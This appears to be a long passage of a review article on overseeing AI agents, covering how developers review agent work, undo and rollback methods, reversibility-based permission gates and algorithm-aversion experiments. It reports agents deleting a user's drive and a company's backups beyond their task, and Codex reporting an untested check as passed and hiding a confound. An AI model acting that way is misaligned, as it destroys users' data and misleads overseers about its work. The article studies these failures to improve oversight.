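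They then gave Codex five research tasks based on publicly documented problems, and ran each task once with the reviews and once without.

| Problem in the task | Codex without the reviews | Codex with the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The plan didn't say which of two scores mattered more | Chose one, and explained the choice only at the end | Asked the user |
| A backup method changed how the program used random numbers | Missed the change | Restored the original method and reran the experiment |
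| Extra training data included samples derived from the data used for scoring | Chose the version with the extra data, which scored 90 out of 120 against 86 | Found the overlap and kept the original version |
| A check of an online service reused a stored response | Reported that the check had passed | Reported that it had not tested a live connection |
| One method had far more tuning than the other | Recommended it as the better method | Reported that the extra tuning might explain its lead |

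In just one of the five tasks, the one with the overlapping data, the reviews led Codex to reject a version it would otherwise have delivered. They mainly affected what the user learned about the work. Each condition was run only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Codex also judged its own work, so the runs show the benefit of a structured self-check, not of an independent reviewer.

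### How developers review an agent's work

Few studies have examined how people review agents' work in their jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. In interviews that lasted an hour on average, they asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four forms of oversight:

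- Control in advance. Developers wrote instruction files, chose settings and listed things the agent must not do. One kept adding to a deny list, while another left the settings alone. Several felt they had little control over how the agent actually worked.
- Planning with the agent. They drafted plans together with the agent, and one developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code himself. They also split the work into small pieces that each changed only a few files, which made it easier to review. They found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed.
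- Monitoring in real time. Developers rarely did this, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.
- Review afterwards. This was the form they discussed most. They read diffs, ran tests, tried the program themselves or asked another model to judge the code.

Monitoring was probably so rare because the tasks were small. For software in production, participants usually gave agents jobs that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so they could wait for the result. Intervening midway also worked poorly. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

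Developers reviewed the work more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while trying to understand code she hadn't written. When developers asked an agent to fix one problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again. Reviewing a 1,000-line program once, and again after each of three rounds of fixes, means reading 4,000 lines. A diff between versions can reduce the reading, but a change to one line can also alter what the unchanged lines do.

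To save time, the developers used four shortcuts.

Some people treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, so they checked the plan closely and paid little attention to what the agent did afterwards. This approach fails when the agent departs from the plan, as Codex did when its backup method changed the random numbers.

Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show him the results, because they were quicker to check than the code. Another thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the product's manager or designer wanted.

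Developers also skimmed summaries, explanations or function names for anything out of place. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, then checked that all the main parts were there. Such a diagram can reveal a missing part, but it may repeat mistakes in the code because the same agent produced both.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where the developers were least able to check it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But two agents can make the same mistake, especially if the prompt is misleading or their models learned from similar data.

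Dhanorkar and colleagues think people need these shortcuts because the systems produce too much to check in full. They may be right, but they did not measure how many errors each shortcut let through, so the study can't show which ones are safe enough to use.

The sample limits how far the findings apply to other users. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere. Most participants were experienced programmers at well-funded companies, where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Less experienced people would probably find review harder. The four forms of oversight also partly reflect the questions, which followed the order of a task. Participants mostly delegated small jobs, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that take an agent hours. Monitoring may matter more for those tasks, and a final review would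 cover much more work.

### Errors that anyone could have inspected

People can miss a mistake even when they have a staging area and enough time to use it. Wang and colleagues found that in 152 of their 695 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 114 of those, the agent had low autonomy, and the error was most often in a finished piece of output that looked correct.

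One of their examples involves Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in a single Lovable app, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The worst was an access check that let in people who hadn't logged in and blocked people who had. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Lovable had featured the app on its website, where it had more than 100,000 views.

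TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that Khan thought the error might have been missed because nobody had properly reviewed the code. Users could inspect the code, but Lovable attracts people who want an app without having to read code. A diff would not have helped them much, because a new app has no earlier version to compare. They could have found the error by trying to open the data both with and without logging in. Lovable told reporters that every project includes a free security scan before publication, and that developers decide whether to follow its recommendations. Such a scan helps only if it detects the error and the developer understands the warning.

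Wang and colleagues appear to have combined two separate findings when they write that more than 170 apps had this backwards check. The figure of 170 comes from March 2025, when Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's rival Replit, and his colleague Kody Low looked for vulnerable Lovable sites. Semafor reports that Palmer had first noticed a site with a misconfigured database. The backwards check was in the one app that Khan examined almost a year later.

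The other example is a 237-page report on the welfare system that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, at a cost of about $290,000. The government published it in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media.

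According to Newsday, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, but did not answer when asked whether AI had caused the errors. In the revised report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service that provides OpenAI's models. It also maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, Fortune (2025) reported in November. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know which findings relied on the invented sources and what else supported those findings.

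Deloitte and the government department both had the full text before publication. Looking up one reference takes a minute or two, but an invented reference looks like a real one, so a reviewer has no reason to check it. Rudge's expertise in the subject probably helped him spot the problem. If Deloitte had been required to attach a copy of the cited page to each reference, the person preparing the report would have discovered that some of the papers did not exist.

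### When there is too much to review

The most serious objection to relying on review is that agents can produce work faster than people can check it. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study complained about the volume of code, and one said he couldn't follow and criticise every step if he wanted to work quickly. Hiring more reviewers would use up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Defenders of review usually suggest checking a sample, running automatic tests or having a second model do the first reading.

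Sampling works best when there are many similar items and a few errors are tolerable. A random sample of 20 would probably miss all 30 receipts among the 1,140 selected messages, but a random sample of 107 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, which is enough to show that the agent's rule is wrong. But if only one of the selected messages is important, a sample of 107 has about a 9% chance of including it. Sampling can just as easily miss a single backwards access check in a large program.

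Reviewers can improve their odds of catching errors by concentrating on the riskiest parts of the work. Some of the developers did something like this when they checked that an analysis had included the important files, or started with the main features the agent had changed. The evidence that such spot checks work is weak, because it comes from developers describing their own habits, without a count of the errors they missed.

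Tests can check a whole program in minutes, but only for the problems their writers thought of. To show that passing tests doesn't prove a program is correct, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to the code for 100 programming tasks. Each change made a program behave differently from its documentation, yet all the existing tests still passed. A new test could detect each change. The team chose changes that the existing tests would miss, so the experiment can't show how often agents make such errors by accident.

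Written work can have tests too. A simple program could have searched for every paper cited in Deloitte's report and listed those it couldn't find. It would not have detected a real paper that didn't support the claim it was cited for.

A second model can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. Sun and colleagues tested this with the 500 altered pieces of code and with 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The reviewing model had to find the decision the user was about to object to. They also mixed 50 examples of each kind with 50 that contained nothing worth raising, to see how often three models gave false alarms. Each pair of figures in the table shows a model's result with the original material, then with the evidence map.

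| Reviewing model | Altered code: problems flagged | Altered code: false alarms | Real sessions: problems flagged | Real sessions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% → 86% | 52% → 58% | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% → 88% | 38% → 22% | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% → 76% | 24% → 12% | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

The map usually helped, but the models were still very unreliable. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost every real session whether or not it contained a problem, so its 94% is weak evidence that it can tell which sessions have problems. GLM-5.3 raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems.

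Half of the examples in this test contained a problem, which is probably more than in ordinary work. If only 50 of 1,000 sessions contained one, GLM-5.3, at its rates with the map, would send the user 179 alerts, 27 of them justified, and would miss 23 problems. Reading 179 sessions is much less work than reading 1,000, but so many false alarms may cause the same fatigue that approval requests do.

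Raising an alert is also easier than explaining what is wrong. In Sun and colleagues' main test, two AI models scored eight others from 0 to 1 on how well they identified the decision the user would object to. The map improved the scores of seven, but none of the eight scored above 0.52. The two scoring models gave noticeably different marks on this measure, although they agreed about which models the map had helped.

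Reviewing models also do worse when there is more to read. On average, three of them found a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The map raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points. But when Sun and colleagues examined these three models' failures on real sessions, the evidence had been in front of the model every time.

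None of these tests included a human reviewer, so they can't show whether people make better decisions with a model's findings than without them. The developers' habit of breaking work into small pieces avoids some of the problem, because each review covers less material. But the developer has to return more often, which makes delegating a long task less convenient.

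## Undoing what an AI system has done

A user who finds a mistake after the commit point usually wants to undo it. Strictly, undoing an action means putting everything it changed into the state it would be in if the action had never happened. That state can differ from the one before the action, because people may have made other changes since. Four methods come close to this or seem to come close.

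- Rollback returns a system to a checkpoint, a state saved before the action. The software doesn't need to know what the action did, but it also discards everything else that has changed since the checkpoint.
- An inverse action exactly reverses one earlier action. If the agent moved a message to the bin, moving it back to its old folder is the inverse.
- Compensation offsets an action without erasing it, as a refund does after a charge.
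- Delayed commitment holds an action back for a while so that the user can cancel it. Nothing has taken effect yet, so there is nothing to undo, although products often call the button "undo".

Some everyday cases are harder to classify than they look.

| Case | What happens | Which method it is |
|---|---|---|
| A user presses "undo send" a few seconds after sending an email | The mail service was still holding the message and drops it | Delayed commitment. Once the delay is over, the button no longer works |
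| A shop refunds a purchase | A second payment returns the money | Compensation. Both payments stay on record, and the user may have lost a fee |
| A user restores a deleted file from last night's backup | An older copy replaces the missing file | Rollback. It is an exact undo only if nobody changed the file after the backup |
| An agent posts a password in public, then deletes the post | The post disappears, but people who saw it still have the password | Not an undo. A new password is compensation, which prevents further use but doesn't recover data someone has already copied |
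| An agent gives up a member's place on a waiting list, and someone else takes it | The old list still exists in a backup | Rollback is possible, but it would take the place away from the other person |

In the real waiting-list incident mentioned earlier, the agent might have had no fair way to restore the member's place, even with full access to the booking system. The club could have offered the member the next free place, but some people might not consider that adequate compensation. An action is irreversible when it can be neither rolled back nor adequately compensated for, so people can reasonably disagree about which actions are irreversible.

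### Undoing the latest change, or only one

Most word processors use linear undo. The program keeps a list of changes, each with the information needed to reverse it, and reverses the latest one first. To undo the tenth-latest change, the user must first undo the nine that came after it. This is reliable because the program reverses each change when the document is exactly as that change left it.

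Selective undo reverses one change and keeps the later ones. If an agent deletes the second paragraph of a letter and the user then corrects the fifth, the program can restore the second without touching the correction. But if the agent rewrites a sentence and the user then fixes a word in it, the program can't determine which words the user would want.

Agents make selective undo more important because the user and their colleagues often work on the same files while the agent is running, so the latest change may not be the agent's. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several simple undo procedures on files, databases and browsers. The table shows some that failed.

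| Undo procedure | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a file with the copy saved before the agent's edit | A colleague has edited another paragraph since | The colleague's work disappears |
| Step back one commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, a version control program | A colleague has made a later commit | Git removes the colleague's commit from the branch and keeps the agent's |
| Undo the agent's commit in Git | The agent made it in the middle of merging two branches | The files come back, but Git's record of the unfinished merge is lost |
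| Delete a database table that the agent created | Someone has added a row to it since | The database looks just as it did at the start, and the new row is gone |
| Reopen a browser tab that the agent closed | The tab held an unsaved draft in a formatted-text editor | The draft is empty in all three browsers tested |

Reopening a closed tab restored drafts in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari only if the page had been saving them. A rule that treats closing a tab as always or never reversible would therefore sometimes be wrong.

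In the file tests, two safeguards prevented the loss of the colleague's work. The simpler one leaves the file alone if it has changed since the agent's edit. The other, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it made no change, so a person still had to decide.

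Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to test particular claims about undo, and used only a few invented files and records for each. The results show that the procedures can fail, but not how often. They made the edits one after another, so they did not test what happens if a colleague is typing while the undo runs.

### Sagas: undoing a task in several steps

No single checkpoint can cover a trip, because the airline, the hotel and the conference organiser each keep their own records. Database engineers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that belong together, and a database normally makes either all of them or none. To do this, it usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. If the transaction takes hours, perhaps because it is waiting for someone to type, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

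Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into short ones that each release their records immediately. The programmer writes a compensating transaction for each step. If the steps are T1 to Tn and the compensations are C1, C2 and so on, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

T1, T2, …, Tn

or

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

If a step fails, the system compensates for each completed step in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a flight to Lisbon and reserves a hotel, but can't register the user for the conference because it is full. The system would cancel the hotel first, then the flight.

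| Order | Transaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: book the flight | The airline charges €310 |
| 2 | T2: reserve the hotel | The hotel confirms the room |
| 3 | T3: register for the conference | Fails, and changes nothing |
| 4 | C2: cancel the hotel | The hotel releases the room without a fee |
| 5 | C1: cancel the flight | The airline refunds €250 and keeps €60 |

The saga worked as guaranteed, but the user has no trip and has lost €60. Registering first would have avoided this loss, because the agent would have learned that the conference was full before booking anything. When the order is flexible, an agent should first try the steps most likely to fail and put off those that are costly to reverse.

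The system also logs every step, along with the details needed for its compensation, such as the booking reference. If the computer crashes after cancelling the hotel, the system reads the log when it restarts and cancels the flight. An agent that keeps those references only in its conversation could lose them when the software condenses the conversation, which is how Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait.

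Compensation should reverse the effect of the agent's action, not restore the old data. Garcia-Molina and Salem explain this with an airline's count of reservations. Suppose the count is 100, the agent's booking makes it 101, and three other people then book, which makes it 104. Cancelling the agent's booking should lower the count to 103. Resetting it to 100 would also remove the other three bookings from the count.

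Sagas have two weaknesses that matter for agents. Other people can see and act on a half-finished saga, so a colleague may arrange a meeting around a flight that the agent cancels an hour later. A compensation can also fail, for instance because of a bug in its code, leaving the system unable to finish the task or back out of it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative compensation in advance or having a person correct the problem, which they call inelegant but practical.

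### Classes of reversibility

Sorting actions in advance by how reversible they are could let software pick out the ones that need the user's attention. For this purpose, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five, numbered R0 to R4, and suggest a rule for each class.

| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example | Suggested rule for R0 to R4 |
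|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent: changes nothing outside the agent | R0, no effect | Search the inbox | Act |
| Reversible: an exact inverse exists | R1, restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable: a further action makes the result acceptable | R2, compensable at a known, limited cost | Reserve a room that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
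| No separate class | R3, hard to recover: needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can open an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible: no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | R4, irreversible | Publish a secret, or destroy the only copy of a file | Never act without the user's explicit authorisation |

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, because the recipient can't unread it. A correction is good enough if the agent got the hotel check-in time wrong, but not if it sent a customer's medical records to a stranger. Neither scheme measures how much harm an action does, so a designer who uses them must judge severity separately.

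R1 requires that someone recorded the full earlier state, that the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log that shows an agent deleted a file but doesn't contain the file meets none of these conditions.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (number of available tools)

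Suppose the assistant has eight tools. Four of them search mail, compare fares, move messages to and from the bin, and create or delete drafts. These are idempotent or reversible. The other four, which book flights, reserve hotels, send email and empty the bin, are neither, so ρ is 0.5.

The ratio ρ is a rough warning at best. Zhai and colleagues derive from it that a run of *n* actions should include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* whose reversal has an unavoidable cost. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it moves 1,140 newsletters to the bin, books one flight and reserves one hotel, the formula predicts at least 571 such actions, but only the two bookings qualify. Counting each tool once also ignores how much damage each action can do. A single call to empty the bin could do more than all the other actions combined.

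The paper's main theoretical claim is more convincing. Once an agent has done something that conflicts with what the user now wants, better planning can't remove the cost of reversing it. A better model may avoid sending the wrong email, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. Developers can lower the cost of reversal only by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or moving the irreversible steps to the end.

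### Asking permission according to class

Waghmare and Sufi turned their classes into a gate that checks each action before it runs. By default, it prompts the user about R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the product's existing permission settings. It treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4.

The gate relies on a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The standard already lets developers label tools as read-only or destructive, but those labels cannot express compensation. For 61 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, using the labels instead of the registry changed whether the gate would ask.

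The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Many disagreements came from different assumptions, for example about whether an outsider might see a change. The study had no second independent reviewer to show how far people agree on the classes.

The team replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to estimate how the gate would behave. Some of the runs came from a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack an agent. The table compares the gate with two simpler rules.

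| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility gate | 1,904 | 29 |

The gate stopped 29 attacks and the rule about changing data stopped 18, with almost the same number of requests. All 11 additional attacks involved visits to web pages, which the gate treated as a possible way to leak what the agent had read. When the team counted those visits as ordinary reading, the gate also stopped 18. The classes did not reduce interruptions either. The replay stops at the request, so it doesn't test whether a user would have refused.

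Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule in *POLAR*, which blocks an action instead of asking about it. Their software uses a manually written map of each tool's possible inverses to look for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80.

The gate was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecommunications company. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest scored lower than before. On the shop's tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A customer may want something that can't be reversed, and a gate that refuses it prevents the model from completing the task. The scores measure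 completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

### Changing the request halfway through

Undo can also help a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. The agent could start again from nothing, but that wastes the steps that are still useful. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule called earliest-conflict rollback:

1. Read through the completed actions from the beginning, and use a language model to find the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request.
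2. Go back to the point just before it. Reverse or compensate for that action and all the later ones that changed something, and report any that are irreversible or deal with them some other way.
3. Make a new plan from there, with the updated request.

Suppose the agent has compared fares, booked a flight and reserved a hotel, and the user then decides to stay with a friend. The hotel reservation is the first action that conflicts with the new plan, so the agent cancels it and keeps the flight. If the user changes the flight instead, the rule also cancels the hotel, even if the dates still suit. The rule is a form of linear undo, and selective undo could keep the room. Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule has the lowest cost under their assumptions, but the proof compares only different points to go back to and doesn't cover keeping some of the later actions.

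The published procedure reverses actions in the order they were taken, whereas a saga starts with the most recent. The order doesn't matter for independent bookings, but it can matter if the hotel gave a discount that depended on the flight.

The team tested the rule on StreamBench, which has three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and publishing a report. In each run, the simulated user made a request that contradicted something the agent had already done. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores over 144 runs of each method with the model DeepSeek-V3.

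| Method | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undoes everything and restarts | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Adds the new request and carries on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignores the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rollback and restarting produced results of similar quality. Rollback discarded far fewer steps but took more computation, using about 17% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It is most advantageous when steps such as bookings or messages would be expensive or difficult to reverse.

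The benefit of rollback also depended on how the user changed the request. Rollback raised the score from 1.92 to 2.72 when the user narrowed the request, but made little difference when the user only added a requirement (3.60 with rollback, 3.63 without). With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, rollback raised the score by only 0.03 points. All the tools were simulated, so every cancellation worked as described.

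### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint can cover files, the conversation, and the wider environment, such as databases and running programs. Restoring only one of these can mislead the agent. If only the files are restored, the agent may believe it has already fixed a bug that the restore has brought back. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with file changes it has no record of making.

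Coding agents offer checkpoints that let users return to an earlier state, but these don't cover some important changes. Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025, letting users restore the code, the conversation or both. They covered Claude's file edits but not the user's edits or the effects of shell commands, and Anthropic recommended using them with version control. Cursor's checkpoints also saved its agent's code changes, separately from Git, and did not track manual edits.

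Checkpoints that leave out shell commands have a serious gap, because an agent can delete a file with a shell command as easily as with an editing tool. A checkpoint on the user's computer also can't recall an email or a payment. A user who sees a "restore" button may reasonably assume that it covers everything the agent did since the checkpoint.

### Restoring files and conversation together

*AgentRewind* is a system that saves the conversation and the files at the same moments. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, designed it for agents that get stuck on long engineering tasks. The agent itself decides when to go back, so the system automates recovery and doesn't wait for a user to notice the problem. It works as follows:

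1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the software saves everything the model can read, together with the state of the project folder.
2. If the agent judges that it can't make progress, it asks for a list of earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each one.
3. It picks a point and writes a note to itself about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The software ends the current attempt and restores the files and the conversation to that point. It reads the earlier results from a log and does not run the commands again, so a payment made before that point would not go through twice.
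5. It adds the note to the restored conversation, and the agent continues from there.

The team built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

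| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Have a second model check each action first | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why undoing only some of an agent's actions can help. The agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without changing six that were deliberately broken. With a wrong setting, the catalogue tool overwrote those six with valid images. The agent that continued from there tried to recreate the broken files but could not match the originals. The agent that started over recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue tool, so it recovered the files and kept its repairs.

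Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation goes back, files stay | 43.9% |
| Files go back, conversation stays | 65.9% |
| Both go back, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation gave a worse result than the 62.2% from not going back at all. This is a reason to be careful with products that let users restore the conversation without the files. Without the note, an agent forgets its failed attempt entirely and will often repeat it.

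The team also took 50 runs that had already failed and let the agent try again from the same state. It completed 30% of the tasks when it could go back and 8% when it could only continue.

These tasks suit rollback unusually well. A program alerted the agent when something was wrong, whereas a real user might not notice for weeks. Many involved operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as rewriting a project's history, although each task had a solution that needed no rollback. Almost everything that mattered was inside one folder. AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. Even inside the folder, it leaves out files that hold secrets and doesn't restore a Git history kept at the top level.

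### Acting first and checking afterwards

If undo were reliable, users could let an agent act and then inspect the result themselves, instead of approving each step. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code or command that will produce it, just as it is better to taste a cake than to check the recipe. They accept that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

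GoEX, a system by Patil and colleagues, runs the actions a language model proposes. In one of its two kinds of undo, the model writes a reverse action to go with each action. For files and databases, GoEX tries both on a test copy to check whether the reverse action cancels the original. For requests to online services, it records whether a reversal worked and reuses that result. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but that one mistake could involve the user's only copy of something. Developers can avoid the risk by restricting the agent to actions they have already paired with a working reversal.

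The second kind uses saved versions. For files, GoEX relies on Git. For databases, it delays the commit by leaving a transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This guarantees an exact reversal, but other people may have to wait while the user decides. Sagas were invented to avoid that wait, but they give up the guarantee.

GoEX can't undo everything, so it is also designed to give the agent only the permissions it needs. Patil and colleagues call this damage confinement. The first version chose which accounts to unlock by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. A request to "send a Slack message" would unlock Slack but not the user's bank account.

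Patil and colleagues present a design but don't test how well it works. Some of their examples also show that an "undo" may not reverse all the effects of an action. They suggest deleting a Slack message to undo sending it, but a colleague may already have read it. Their proposal for deleted email is sounder because the software saves a local copy before it deletes anything. The user can then reverse a deletion that might otherwise be permanent, provided that the copy is stored where the agent can't delete it too.

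### When there is nothing to go back to

An undo can fail because there was never a way to recover the data or because the agent destroyed the means of recovery along with it. Tom's Hardware reported that in late 2025, an agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity was supposed to clear a project's temporary files but deleted the contents of the user's entire D: drive. The command it used bypassed the Windows Recycle Bin, and recovery software could not bring back the user's pictures and videos. A checkpoint that doesn't cover changes made by shell commands would not have helped. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the live database.

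A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite it. It also has to be recent, and someone has to have tried restoring from it. Otherwise the user may not learn that it is incomplete until they need it.

When an agent keeps a memory between sessions, a mistake can persist there too. Suppose an email agent wrongly concludes that a certain shop sends only advertising, and deletes its receipts. Recovering the receipts doesn't correct that conclusion, so the agent may delete the next receipt as well. To undo the mistake fully, the user would have to find and remove the wrong memory and any summaries based on it, and trace the other decisions it influenced.

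There has been little research on undoing the decisions of AI agents that rely on information kept from earlier sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to such agents. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions that the information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

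The review does not cover every published work, and its count depends on how the team classified each one. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, deletion and related controls, so the shortage is unlikely to come from overlooking the subject. Rollback appeared in none of the works they coded for 2023 and in fewer than 10% of those from 2026.

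## Experiments that compare earlier and later control

Few experiments have compared control at one point in a task with control at another. In the oldest ones, which are about forecasting, a person decides whether to rely on a statistical model, and researchers vary what the person can change. Newer experiments use agents and measure whether a user's involvement improves the work.

### Willingness to use an algorithm

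Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it makes better forecasts than they do. It is especially strong after they see the algorithm make a mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) suspected that people mainly dislike being unable to intervene when they think the algorithm is wrong, so they tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers.

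In the first of four experiments, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a maths test. Accurate estimates earned them up to $5. A statistical model estimated the ranks from the same facts, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then had to choose between the model's estimates and their own. Of those who couldn't change the model's estimates, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles.

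The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its estimates. The figure was 71% when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2, even though a two-percentile adjustment can barely affect the result.

People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. Larger changes could cancel this benefit. In an experiment on airline passenger numbers, some participants could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number. They chose the model about as often as people who could make only small adjustments (77% against 75%), but were no more accurate on average than people who couldn't change it.

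*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Showing participants charts of how the model used factors such as temperature and time of day made little difference. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't.

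People's adjustments sometimes improve a model's forecasts. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Those 67 evidently did better by correcting a good forecast than they would have by forecasting from scratch.

### Process control and outcome control

*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of influence over an algorithm. Outcome control is the ability to appeal or modify its predictions, as in the experiments above. Process control is the ability to influence how developers build the algorithm, for example by choosing what information it uses.

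In March 2021, researchers in Germany compared a form of earlier control with a form of later control in a laboratory experiment with 157 students. Each student forecast a share price ten times, using four factors that affected it. Before starting, students chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on an algorithm's. The researchers randomly varied what students could change if they chose the algorithm.

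| What students could change | Share who chose the algorithm | Average forecast error of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.2% | €16.18 |
| Each forecast, by up to €5 | 69.2% | €15.14 |
| The weight of one input, once | 58.5% | €15.15 |

A significantly larger share of students chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, but not when they could adjust its input. The researchers concluded that people want the final say over the result.

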